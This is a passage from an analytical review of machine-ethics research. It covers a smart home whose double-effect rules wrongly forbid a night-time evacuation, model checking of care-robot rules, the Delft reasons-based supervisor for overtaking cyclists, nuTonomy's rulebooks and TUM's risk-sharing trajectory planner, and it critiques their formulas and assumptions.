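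The fourth condition forbids turning on the lights however small the cost, even if it were a thousandth of a point and safety were worth a million. Being this strict makes sense when the harm is killing a donor, but not when it is an electricity bill.

Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition, but the model as printed also fails two others. It fails the second because it lists the lights being on, which is worth −1, as an intended consequence. It fails the third because the intended consequence of the evacuation is that people leave the house, which has no value of its own in the model. Only safety does, and the model does not list safety as intended. Under the printed model, the home would not evacuate people even in daylight, when it doesn't need the lights. Dennis and Fisher call this a simplified version, so the full model may not have had these extra faults.

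The researchers who built Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further result of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then be neutral, and the electricity they consume would be worth −1. Since nobody escapes by means of the electricity bill, the cost becomes a side effect:

| Condition for doing both | Printed model | After the repair |
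|---|---|---|
| Action not bad in itself | Met | Met |
| No bad consequence intended | Not met | Met |
| Some good consequence intended | Not met | Not met |
| No bad means to a good end | Not met | Met |
| More good than bad overall | Met | Met |

To meet the remaining condition, the model would also have to include people's safety as an intended consequence of evacuating, which is easy to add.

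The repair is reasonable, and one of the examples from 2021 already assigns the cost to the electricity consumed. But whether it works depends on how the modeller draws the chain of causes. A lamp has to draw current before it gives light, so a modeller could treat using electricity as the means by which people see, which would forbid the evacuation again. Whether people get out of the house should not depend on this choice.

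### Correct reasoning and correct principles

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that researchers can check. One is whether the agent's implementation applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least unethical option. The other is closer to validation and concerns the principles themselves, which researchers check with scenarios such as the aircraft's emergency landing.

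The NAO robot passed the implementation check. The smart home would presumably have passed one too, because it applied double effect exactly as its designers had defined it. A scenario check exposes the fault by testing whether the home evacuates whenever there is a fire, day or night. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify this property.

The robot's principles have had much less scrutiny than its reasoning, and Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the proofs do not show whether Asimov's order matches what stakeholders value. In some situations it clearly would not. The simulation assumes that people don't know what is dangerous, so the robot would step in front of a firefighter who was deliberately walking towards a hazard. In their 2018 survey, they suggest that a home-support robot might check whether a smoker knows the risks and then leave him to smoke. A robot that ranks protection from harm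 above obedience would have to keep interfering, and all the proofs about it would still hold.

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by asking stakeholders to approve a system's values and their order of priority. They argue that a program that follows these values is correct by construction and needs no further verification. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. Each statement in its model is easy to accept: lights use resources, safety matters more, people need to see to get out, and bad means do not justify good ends. The flaw appears only when someone works out what these statements imply together, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would miss it, especially those without training in logic.

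No stakeholders saw the model, so this last point is a guess, but it is probably right because the experts who wrote the model missed the problem themselves. A single counterexample refutes the claim that approval guarantees correct behaviour, but it does not show how often approved models go wrong.

Approval also depends on who is asked. In an ethics statement at the end of the 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues ask who is consulted, who is left out, and when society's values should override the household's. An overnight guest, for example, has as much interest in being evacuated as the owner who chose the settings.

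### Would better consultation have caught it?

A defender of sign-off could reply that the consultation in this story was poor. If someone had asked the residents what the house should do about a fire at night, they would have said to turn on the lights and get everyone out. Dennis and Fisher answer that thorough consultation is not always possible, because a system may learn its users' values after it is deployed. They suggest that the system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with them.

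This answer does not help with the smart home in their example, whose values were fixed in advance. Asking what the home would do in a fire at night would have exposed the fault, but that is a scenario test, and relying on it means accepting that people have to approve the behaviour as well as the values.

Later work suggests that consulting a varied group of experts can still leave many faults in the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking rules written in a simple language of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless…". Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, wrote 233 rules for systems such as care robots. The tool found 40 problems in them, about one for every six rules, though some types of problem are harmless, such as a rule that repeats another.

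Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example very similar to the smart home. Their robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments, and the project chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Under one rule, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Under another, it must call within four minutes if the person is lying on the floor, but if the person does not agree, it must not call for four minutes.

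Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The alarm requires the robot to call for help by the third minute, but the refusal forbids it from calling until the fourth. As in the smart home, a principle that everybody accepts, here respect for a person's wishes, blocks a rescue from a fire. An automatic search for conflicting rules finds the clash. The researchers suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which resolves the conflict but also weakens the person's right to refuse help after an ordinary fall. An exception for fires would be more precise, and their description of the robot in operation does give the smoke alarm priority.

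A separate check found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because someone who is unconscious cannot consent. To fix this, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers. Calinescu and colleagues treat such problems as a reason to go back to the stakeholders, and to cancel the project if no acceptable set of rules and abilities can be found.

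Model checking also covers the implementation. One candidate design let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The model checker found a counterexample in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot called for help too late.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another problem with consent. A patient changes what she has agreed to while a system is monitoring her vital signs outdoors. Her new consent requires the system to stop tracking her, but its medical goal requires it to continue, so the controller gets stuck. This is a small version of the case that worried Dennis and Fisher, in which values change after the designers have finished. The tool found the conflict beforehand because somebody had written the change of consent into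 the rules.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that experts and stakeholders revise the rules until no conflicts remain, and that software then enforces them while the system runs. But a search for conflicts would not necessarily have saved the people in the smart home, because its principles forbade the evacuation without contradicting one another. The tool that Kolyakov and colleagues used can also detect rules that prevent the system from doing something it needs to be able to do. That check would catch the fault if somebody had listed getting people out at night as one of the system's necessary functions.

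*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes another way to check principles, an "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues. A machine and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. Any ethicist would disagree with the smart home about a fire at night. But the home could still pass if the test had fifty questions and the other forty-nine were about lights and games consoles.

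## A supervisor that weighs the reasons of driver, cyclist and policymaker

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands try to make software represent the people its decisions affect, at least as numbers, whereas the people in the burning smart home had no say in its principles. Their test case is a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where a solid line forbids overtaking. The driver wants to get past, the cyclist wants room, and the policymaker responsible for the line wants traffic to keep to its own side.

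*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that estimates how satisfied the driver, cyclist and policymaker would each be, and triggers a search for a new route when any of them is too dissatisfied. The group has also published a method for scoring whole manoeuvres and a study in which 18 experts discussed a similar scene.

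The idea for the scene came from a video in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, while a human driver overtook illegally. The researchers chose it because it is ordinary. Much of the earlier work on the ethics of driverless cars is about unavoidable fatal crashes, which hardly ever happen, whereas cars meet slow cyclists every day.

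### Meaningful human control

The supervisor is based on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics feared that such a weapon could kill civilians without anyone being clearly responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping a system under human control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for what the system does can be traced to a person who was properly informed.

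A reason here is a value or intention that justifies an action, such as staying safe, arriving on time or obeying the law. Control in this sense does not require a person to steer, so a driverless car can satisfy the tracking condition if it slows down because a cyclist needs room. The Tesla responded to the policymaker's reason for painting the line, but not to the driver's reason for wanting to pass.

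The supervisor deals only with tracking. It keeps scores that could help explain a decision afterwards, but it does not settle who is responsible if the car crosses the line and hits somebody. Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not a state that a car can reach. One proposition published with the thesis is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

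### Route search, control and supervision

The car's software has three layers. The first searches for a route. It builds a graph from short, precomputed movements and uses a search algorithm called A* to find the chain of movements with the lowest total cost:

cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness cost + w₃ × obstacle cost + w₄ × traffic-rule cost

The designers choose each weight w, and they normally make w₄ so large that the planner treats the forbidden lane much like an obstacle. Other researchers have put ethical considerations into a cost function like this one, but the Delft group keeps them outside it.

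The second layer is model predictive control, which turns the route into steering and acceleration. At every time step, the controller predicts the car's motion over a short period and chooses inputs that keep it close to the route without abrupt changes. It also slows the car to avoid a collision. But it follows the route it receives, so the car stays behind the line if the route does.

The supervisor, the third layer, rates each stakeholder's satisfaction at every time step from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (completely satisfied). If the lowest score is under 0.7, it triggers a new route search. The planner can then temporarily lower w₄, which allows routes that use the oncoming lane.

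The supervisor has less power than an ethical governor because it can neither block a route nor choose one. Suryana and colleagues present it as a signal that the current plan may no longer suit someone, and leave the choice between new plans to later work. Lowering w₄ is what permits the car to break the rule, which makes sense when the driver is dissatisfied. But if the policymaker's score triggered the search because the car was already in the wrong lane, reducing the penalty for that lane would be the wrong response, and the paper describes no other.

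### Three people as formulas

Each score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit and then falls exponentially:

| Stakeholder | When the score falls | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist | e^(−0.2 × seconds over 10) |
| Cyclist's safety | The car is within 8 metres | e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8) |
| Cyclist's comfort | The car has spent more than 5 seconds within 8 metres | e^(−0.2 × seconds over 5) |
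| Policymaker | The car is over the centre line | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. Every extra second or metre reduces a score by about 18 per cent. The driver's score and both of the cyclist's return to 1 when the car drops back beyond the stated distance. The first paper has sign errors in the cyclist's formulas that would make safety improve as the car came closer. The table follows the second paper, where the signs are correct.

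Suppose the car has spent 12 seconds driving 10 metres behind the cyclist. The driver has waited 2 seconds too long, so the driver's score is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. The cyclist's score is 1 because the car is more than 8 metres away, and the policymaker's is 1 because the car is in its lane. Since 0.67 is below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a new search. If the car had been 7 metres behind for those 12 seconds, the cyclist's score would have been 0.20, the product of 0.82 for safety and 0.25 for comfort.

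The researchers based the time and distance limits on studies of how drivers and cyclists behave, including a field test with an automated vehicle and a cyclist. They chose the exponential shape and the factor of 0.2 themselves, and they say that others can adjust both. They use 0.2 for everyone, although there is no obvious reason why a second of waiting should matter as much to a driver as a metre of lost space does to a cyclist.

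That choice means that, with a factor of 0.2, the policymaker's score does not fall below 0.7 until the car is 1.8 metres over the line. In the second paper the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, so a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705. It could drive there for the rest of the journey without triggering the supervisor, because the policymaker's formula does not include time.

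The driver's formula has a different gap, because it measures time spent close behind the cyclist rather than delay. A car that kept 13 metres back from the start would score 1, or fully satisfied, for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. But at the cyclist's speed in the second paper, 5 kilometres an hour, the car would take 12 minutes to travel a kilometre, instead of 2 at the speed limit. Adding a term for lost time would be easy, but it would remove the only option that currently satisfies all three.

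### Eighteen seconds instead of thirty-five

Suryana and colleagues simulated the scene with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The driver's score began to fall at about 10 seconds and was close to zero by the end. The cyclist's score rose and fell with the distance between the car and the cyclist but declined overall, and the policymaker's score stayed at 1.

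With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds. According to the paper, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, and the planner found a route through the oncoming lane. (By the printed formula, the score should have fallen below 0.7 no earlier than 11.8 seconds. The paper does not explain this small difference.) The car overtook, returned to its lane and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the manoeuvre, and all three ended at 1.

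The two runs show that the mechanism works as intended and that a designer can add it without rebuilding the planner or the controller. They provide much less evidence about whether overtaking was right. The driver saves 17 seconds, and the scores count the cyclist's relief at no longer having a car behind. But no score represents people coming the other way, although the line exists largely to protect them. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds don't capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly country. The lower layers avoid known obstacles, but they can't account for a car still hidden behind the crest of a hill.

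An overtaking car would also trigger the supervisor again. The cyclist's safety score falls below 0.7 once the car is within 6.2 metres, and a car passing a cyclist on a 7-metre-wide road can hardly stay further away than that. The paper's opening problem formulation requires every stakeholder's score to stay at or above 0.7, which makes overtaking impossible there. The paper does not explain how the car handles a second trigger halfway through the manoeuvre, when changing plans could be dangerous.

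### Weights and a balance function

The supervisor detects that somebody is dissatisfied but cannot compare the alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, add that comparison. They calculate each person's score at every time step of a planned manoeuvre and average it over the manoeuvre. They then add up the three averages, each multiplied by a weight for that person. The weights sum to 1, and in the main test each is one third.

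A designer could give the cyclist a weight of zero, which would violate the tracking condition. To discourage this, the researchers multiply the total by a balance function, B, which compares the weights with an ideal set, normally equal ones:

B = (1 − D / L) × M

D is the root mean square difference between the weights and the ideal weights, L is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, and M is the smallest ratio of any weight to its ideal. B is 1 when the weights are equal. If anyone has a weight of zero, M is zero and so is the whole score.

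With weights of 0.2 for the policymaker, 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for the cyclist, D is 0.189, L is 0.577 and M is 0.6. B is then (1 − D/L) × M = (1 − 0.327) × 0.6, or 0.40. The paper gives 0.487, which is the result without dividing D by L.

A limitation in the design matters more than the slip. B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every manoeuvre's score by the same number and cannot change which one wins. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, every option scores low, and the car still picks the one it would have picked without B. The only exception is a weight of exactly zero, which reduces every score to zero and leaves no winner. B therefore does not protect the cyclist, though it could still warn an auditor about lopsided weights.

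The researchers compared four manoeuvres: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker much more weight favoured staying behind. At some weightings, a slight change altered which manoeuvre ranked first. The researchers take this as a reason to choose weights carefully and openly.

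Equal weights favour the manoeuvre that gives the cyclist the least room, which is worrying. The formulas suggest this is partly because closeness is penalised too evenly. Increasing the distance from one metre to two raises the cyclist's safety score only from 0.25 to 0.30, and even a distance of zero, which is a collision, scores 0.20. The score is also averaged over the whole manoeuvre, so a brief close pass has little effect. If the car spends 2 seconds of a 20-second manoeuvre one metre from the cyclist and the safety score is 1 for the rest, the average is still about 0.92. After weighting by one third, the close pass lowers the total by only 0.025. The planner and controller should rule out an actual collision, but a frightening pass scores almost the same as a considerate one.

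Staying behind the cyclist ranked last partly because of how the car followed. If the second paper uses the same driver and cyclist limits as the first, a car that stayed 13 metres back throughout would have scored 1 and ranked above all three overtakes.

### Eighteen experts and a late passenger

For *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (2026), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology and law.

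The interviewer asked what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, such as safety, rule compliance, fairness, comfort, efficiency, environmental impact and adapting to local culture. They also assigned the reasons to four levels, from long-term norms down to moment-by-moment control. Before discussing their differences, the coders agreed well on which reasons were moral (a kappa of 0.77 for one pair, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly better than chance on which were operational. This makes the categories, used as a checklist, more useful than the theory of four levels.

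The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist who was travelling at half the car's speed. The passenger had an important meeting and would be on time only if the car kept up its speed. Double yellow lines prohibited crossing, no safe passing zone was in sight, and the opposite lane was empty for the moment.

When asked what would happen next, some experts predicted the car would stay behind because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Others expected the person inside to take the wheel and overtake. Several also said what the car *should* do. Only one, the group's sole specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said it should stay behind. At least six argued for overtaking. They thought a car crawling behind a bicycle would hold up traffic, tempt others into risky manoeuvres, raise emissions and stress the cyclist. One thought human drivers would find it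 "stupid" to wait beside an empty lane.

The interviewer asked for predictions and only some experts volunteered a judgement, so these numbers should not be read as a vote. Experts also used the same reason to support opposite actions. One cited safety for staying behind, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it for overtaking, because disrupted traffic is risky too. A human factors researcher said that cars should follow the rules when moral guidance is unclear, yet favoured overtaking in this case.

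The interviewer also asked the experts to rank the three stakeholders. One refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, not preferences. The other 17 answered as follows:

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The experts ranked the cyclist first because cyclists are unprotected, and the passenger low because a late arrival matters less than an injury. They disagreed most about the policymaker. Some who ranked the policymaker first said that rules represent the public interest and keep traffic predictable for everyone, including cyclists. The wording of the question probably widened the cyclist's lead over the passenger, since it described the cyclist as concerned about safety and the passenger as concerned about punctuality.

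Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes first. A car should obey the law by default but may deviate in a carefully limited way if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, provided that safety is fully maintained. Any deviation should serve the public good, not only the convenience of the car's occupants.

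The third guideline changes the position taken in the preprint, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues' *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). The preprint had favoured "pragmatic actions" wherever strict legality conflicted with comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as safety did not suffer. It did not analyse the ranking, in which nobody put the passenger first.

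The supervisor fits the later guidelines badly. In the simulation, the car crossed the line because the driver had waited too long. The manoeuvre arguably served more than convenience, since it also ended the cyclist's discomfort, but the car could have done that by dropping back a few metres. The small-gap overtake that scored best under equal weights is even harder to reconcile with putting the cyclist first. Suryana and colleagues write that nobody has yet built their order of priorities into the planning software or tested it there. Until somebody does, the interviews are evidence of what experts think but do not support the particular formulas and weights in the simulations.

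### Designers answering for other people

The car uses fixed assumptions about people instead of consulting them. Its modelled driver becomes impatient after 10 seconds, however urgent the real passenger's trip is, and its modelled cyclist has the same tolerance whatever the real cyclist's age. A robotaxi could at least ask its passenger whether a delay matters. It has no practical way to ask the cyclist, who has more to lose, so some modelling of other people is unavoidable.

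Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their formulas match people's reasons, and they call for studies of whether people feel that a car takes account of them. In the interviews, the experts imagined themselves as the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker in turn, and rated from 0 to 100 how far an overtaking car considered their intentions at seven moments. The researchers could start by comparing those ratings with the scores from the formulas, although the published article analyses the answers only as far as the ranking. Ratings from actual cyclists would be better. The researchers expect the supervisor's explanations to help build trust, but did not test this in the simulations, which involved no human participants.

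A car that runs on a large AI model might respond to people's reasons without a formula for each person. Vision-language models, which take in images and text, can recommend a manoeuvre and explain it, but the explanation may be a rationalisation that had no influence on the decision. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) used the cyclist scene to test whether reasons influence a model's decisions. They compared its decisions with and without a list of human reasons in its instructions, and varied circumstances such as the time to a collision with oncoming traffic, whether there was a car behind, and the length of the wait.

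The list of reasons moved the model's decisions towards what experts recommended, though the model was more sensitive to some circumstances than to others. Some of the agreement was built in, because the researchers had begun by selecting the model and prompting method that best matched the experts' recommendation. The method also still requires someone to write the list.

### Who sets the weights, and whether the law should have one

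Suryana and colleagues call equal weighting a limitation and say that real situations often need unequal weights. They leave the method for choosing weights to future research and do not say who should set them. They suggest that regulators could use the scores to examine a car's planned behaviour before approving it, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. A regulator could also work backwards from a manoeuvre to the weights that would have produced it. Many weights can produce the same manoeuvre, so this would give a range of possible weights, but that may be enough to show that a manufacturer has been favouring its passengers.

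If manufacturers set the weights, they have an obvious reason to favour the people who pay for the ride. The experts' ranking would support a rule against that, and a regulator could impose a minimum weight for the cyclist. But how well a minimum works depends on the formula the weight multiplies, and the present formula hardly responds to the size of the gap.

The method lets the car trade legal compliance against other people's reasons, but the researchers write that it "does not endorse such violations" and instead reveals tensions between the law and other concerns. They compare the overtake to a driver mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. They add that a designer who wants strict compliance can give the policymaker more weight. They concede that some people, such as police officers, may regard compliance as all or nothing, whereas their formula treats it as a matter of degree.

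The first answer suits the second paper, which only evaluates manoeuvres. It suits the supervisor less well, because the simulated car crosses the line after the planner lowers the cost of doing so. The comparison with the kerb is also generous, since an ambulance crew has a stronger claim on other road users than a driver who has waited 11 seconds. A passenger's hurry is not one of the duties that D'Amato and colleagues rank above the traffic code.

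Giving the policymaker more weight would make violations rarer but wouldn't rule them out, because a large enough gain for the others can still outweigh the policymaker's reasons. A designer who wants a firm limit has to leave the law out of the weighing and write the exceptions separately. One of the British experts pointed out that the law there already has such an exception, which lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour. The cyclist in the second paper's simulation travels at about 3 miles an hour, so in Britain a car that followed the rules could have overtaken as soon as the road was clear, without waiting for anyone to become impatient.

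## Two trajectory planners with ethics built in instead of added on

A trajectory planner is software that computes a car's path and speed over the next few seconds. The Delft supervisor sits outside the planner and can only trigger a new search. Two other groups built the ethical judgement into the planner, so the car applies it whenever it compares possible paths. Engineers at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, ranked the rules a car may have to break. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wrote a formula for distributing risk among everyone on the road.

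### Rules that measure violations

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe nuTonomy's method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule, so each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher for worse violations.

If a rule for a 45 km/h speed limit scored 1 for any speeding, a car that briefly had to exceed the limit could not lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues would instead count the time spent above the limit, or multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they measure the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so braking lowers the score even when the car cannot avoid a collision.

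A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. The rules can come from traffic law, ethics, comfort or local driving habits, and engineers can write them by hand or learn them from data. The order can be partial, so engineers may rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

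In a simplified version of one of their examples, an obstacle stands in the car's lane. The rule against getting stuck has top priority. The rules against crossing the lane boundary and passing too close to the obstacle both rank below it, but are not ranked against each other.

| Trajectory | Gets stuck | Crosses the lane boundary | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
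| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull out round it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Squeezing past beats stopping because it avoids getting stuck and is no worse otherwise. Pulling out also beats stopping, since getting stuck is worse than crossing the boundary. But the rulebook does not rank squeezing past against pulling out. Each breaks a rule that the other keeps, and they do equally well on the top rule.

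Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they let a regulator specify what matters and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to act, so its developers fill the gaps before it drives. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planner on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, pulled out around a stationary vehicle. With the opposite ranking, the car stayed in its lane.

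### What an engineer can change safely

Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change keep every earlier preference between outcomes:

1. ranking two rules that had no order between them;
2. merging rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights;
3. adding a new rule below all the others.

A country could therefore publish a short rulebook, and cities and manufacturers could extend it without overturning it. Adding a rule higher up, however, can change existing preferences. If engineers moved lane keeping to the top in the example, stopping would rank above pulling out. This is a limitation because new traffic laws often concern safety. A rule about stopped school buses, for instance, can't go at the bottom, so engineers would have to recheck the existing preferences.

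The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. The 200 would include rare rules, such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and consider the rest of the order open to discussion. They think national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* likewise offers the method as a guide for regulators and leaves driving style to each manufacturer.

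One of their tests shows why engineers should not settle liability alone. They gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in the car's lane and the other in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse than those others caused, it kept the car in its lane, even though this meant a faster impact with the wrong-way vehicle.

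The liability ranking has a moral defence, because the driver going the wrong way created the danger and the German guidelines protect uninvolved people from those who create a risk. The ranking also suits a company that has to pay for collisions its cars cause. Because the priority is strict, the car would accept a severe crash that was somebody else's fault to avoid a minor one in which it was at fault.

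### How well a rulebook matches people's judgement

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the driverless-car company Motional, tested a rulebook against the opinions of experienced drivers. They built 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, 65 people watched pairs of videos of the same scene and chose the more reasonable driving. Each had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

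Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these answers. It could not compare 118 pairs, mostly because the trajectories passed too close to vehicles on different sides. Helou and colleagues used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data, to settle those. They also trained other models on the same 14 violation scores and measured how often each agreed with the crowd's overall preference:

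| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on pairs it could compare | 78.9% |
| Rulebook plus decision tree, on all pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum learned from the data | 79.1% |
| Random forest, a vote among many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the rulebook did well considering it was written without the data. A learned weighted sum was hardly better than the experts' strict order. But on the pairs where people agreed most, the rulebook with the decision tree got about one in eight wrong, compared with about one in fifteen for the random forest.

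Two pairs show an advantage and a drawback of ranking rules in a strict order. In one, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook matched the majority, but the logistic regression and the random forest both rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. In the other pair, the car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people preferred straying. The rulebook rated the close pass higher because it ranked staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold.

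The scenes had no cyclists, traffic lights or bad weather, and the other road users never reacted to the car. The participants also judged as spectators rather than as people standing at the kerb.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a larger rulebook on the same data. They sorted 19 rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and rules that make the car predictable, so that people could reorder a few groups instead of every rule. One fixed order agreed with the crowd 80.9 per cent of the time. Choosing the best order for each scene raised this to 86.0 per cent. They chose each order using the same crowd answers they scored it against, so 86.0 per cent is the most that reordering the groups below safety could achieve, not a forecast for new scenes.

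In one scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The fixed order made the car swerve to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues think this is because the pedestrians were causing the problem. The results also depended on definitions. When only the car's centre had to be on the correct side, instead of the whole car, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

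### A formula for sharing risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, start from risk instead of rules. At each time step, their planner generates many possible trajectories. For each one, it calculates the risk to every road user:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

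A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, and these predictions are used to calculate the probability of a collision. A formula fitted to American crash records estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed and on whether a vehicle protects them. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The formula leaves out property damage, and it also leaves out age and gender, as the German guidelines require.

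The planner then combines four principles into one cost:

| Principle | What it does |
|---|---|
| Bayes | Penalises the average risk across all road users |
| Equality | Penalises differences in risk between road users |
| Maximin | Penalises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to risks for people who helped to create them |

cost of risk = w_B × (Bayes − responsibility) + w_E × equality + w_M × maximin

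Each w is a weight. A fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, sets a limit that the planner may exceed only if it has no other option. If any trajectory stays within the limit, the planner considers lost time and comfort as well as the cost of risk. Otherwise, it considers only the cost of risk. In one example, overtaking some cyclists is too risky, so the car stays behind them.

For his doctoral thesis, Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to choose between distributions of risk for two strangers. One question works out like this:

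| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | 70% chance of harm 0.4 |
| Person 2 | No risk | 20% chance of harm 1.0 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Difference in risk (equality) | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Greatest harm (maximin) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Option A puts all the risk on one person, while option B shares it but could do somebody the greatest possible harm. With equal weights for the three principles, both options score 0.44. In a survey of 247 people, the average weights were 53.5 per cent for Bayes, 34.7 for maximin and 11.7 for equality. With those weights, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.48, so the planner chooses A, which has the lower score. Most participants were men in their twenties, Germans were overrepresented, and answers varied widely, so these weights are far from the social consensus that Geisslinger and colleagues want.

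The responsibility principle is the most debatable. It gives less weight to a road user who breaks a traffic rule, partly so that pedestrians don't step out just because they know the car will stop. Motor vehicles always carry some responsibility because they are heavy and fast. But a child who runs out from behind a parked car may break a rule too, and a planner that ignores age can't make an exception for her. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with somebody who runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

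The preprint's formula for responsibility also has a fault, because the Bayes term is an average over all road users but the responsibility term is a sum. With ten road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.1 in the average. The risk to a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.2 would then have a total weight of 0.1 − 0.2, or −0.1, and these two terms would reward the planner for endangering her. The researchers write that this never happens, so the responsibility term presumably needs averaging too.

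### Who suffers less harm

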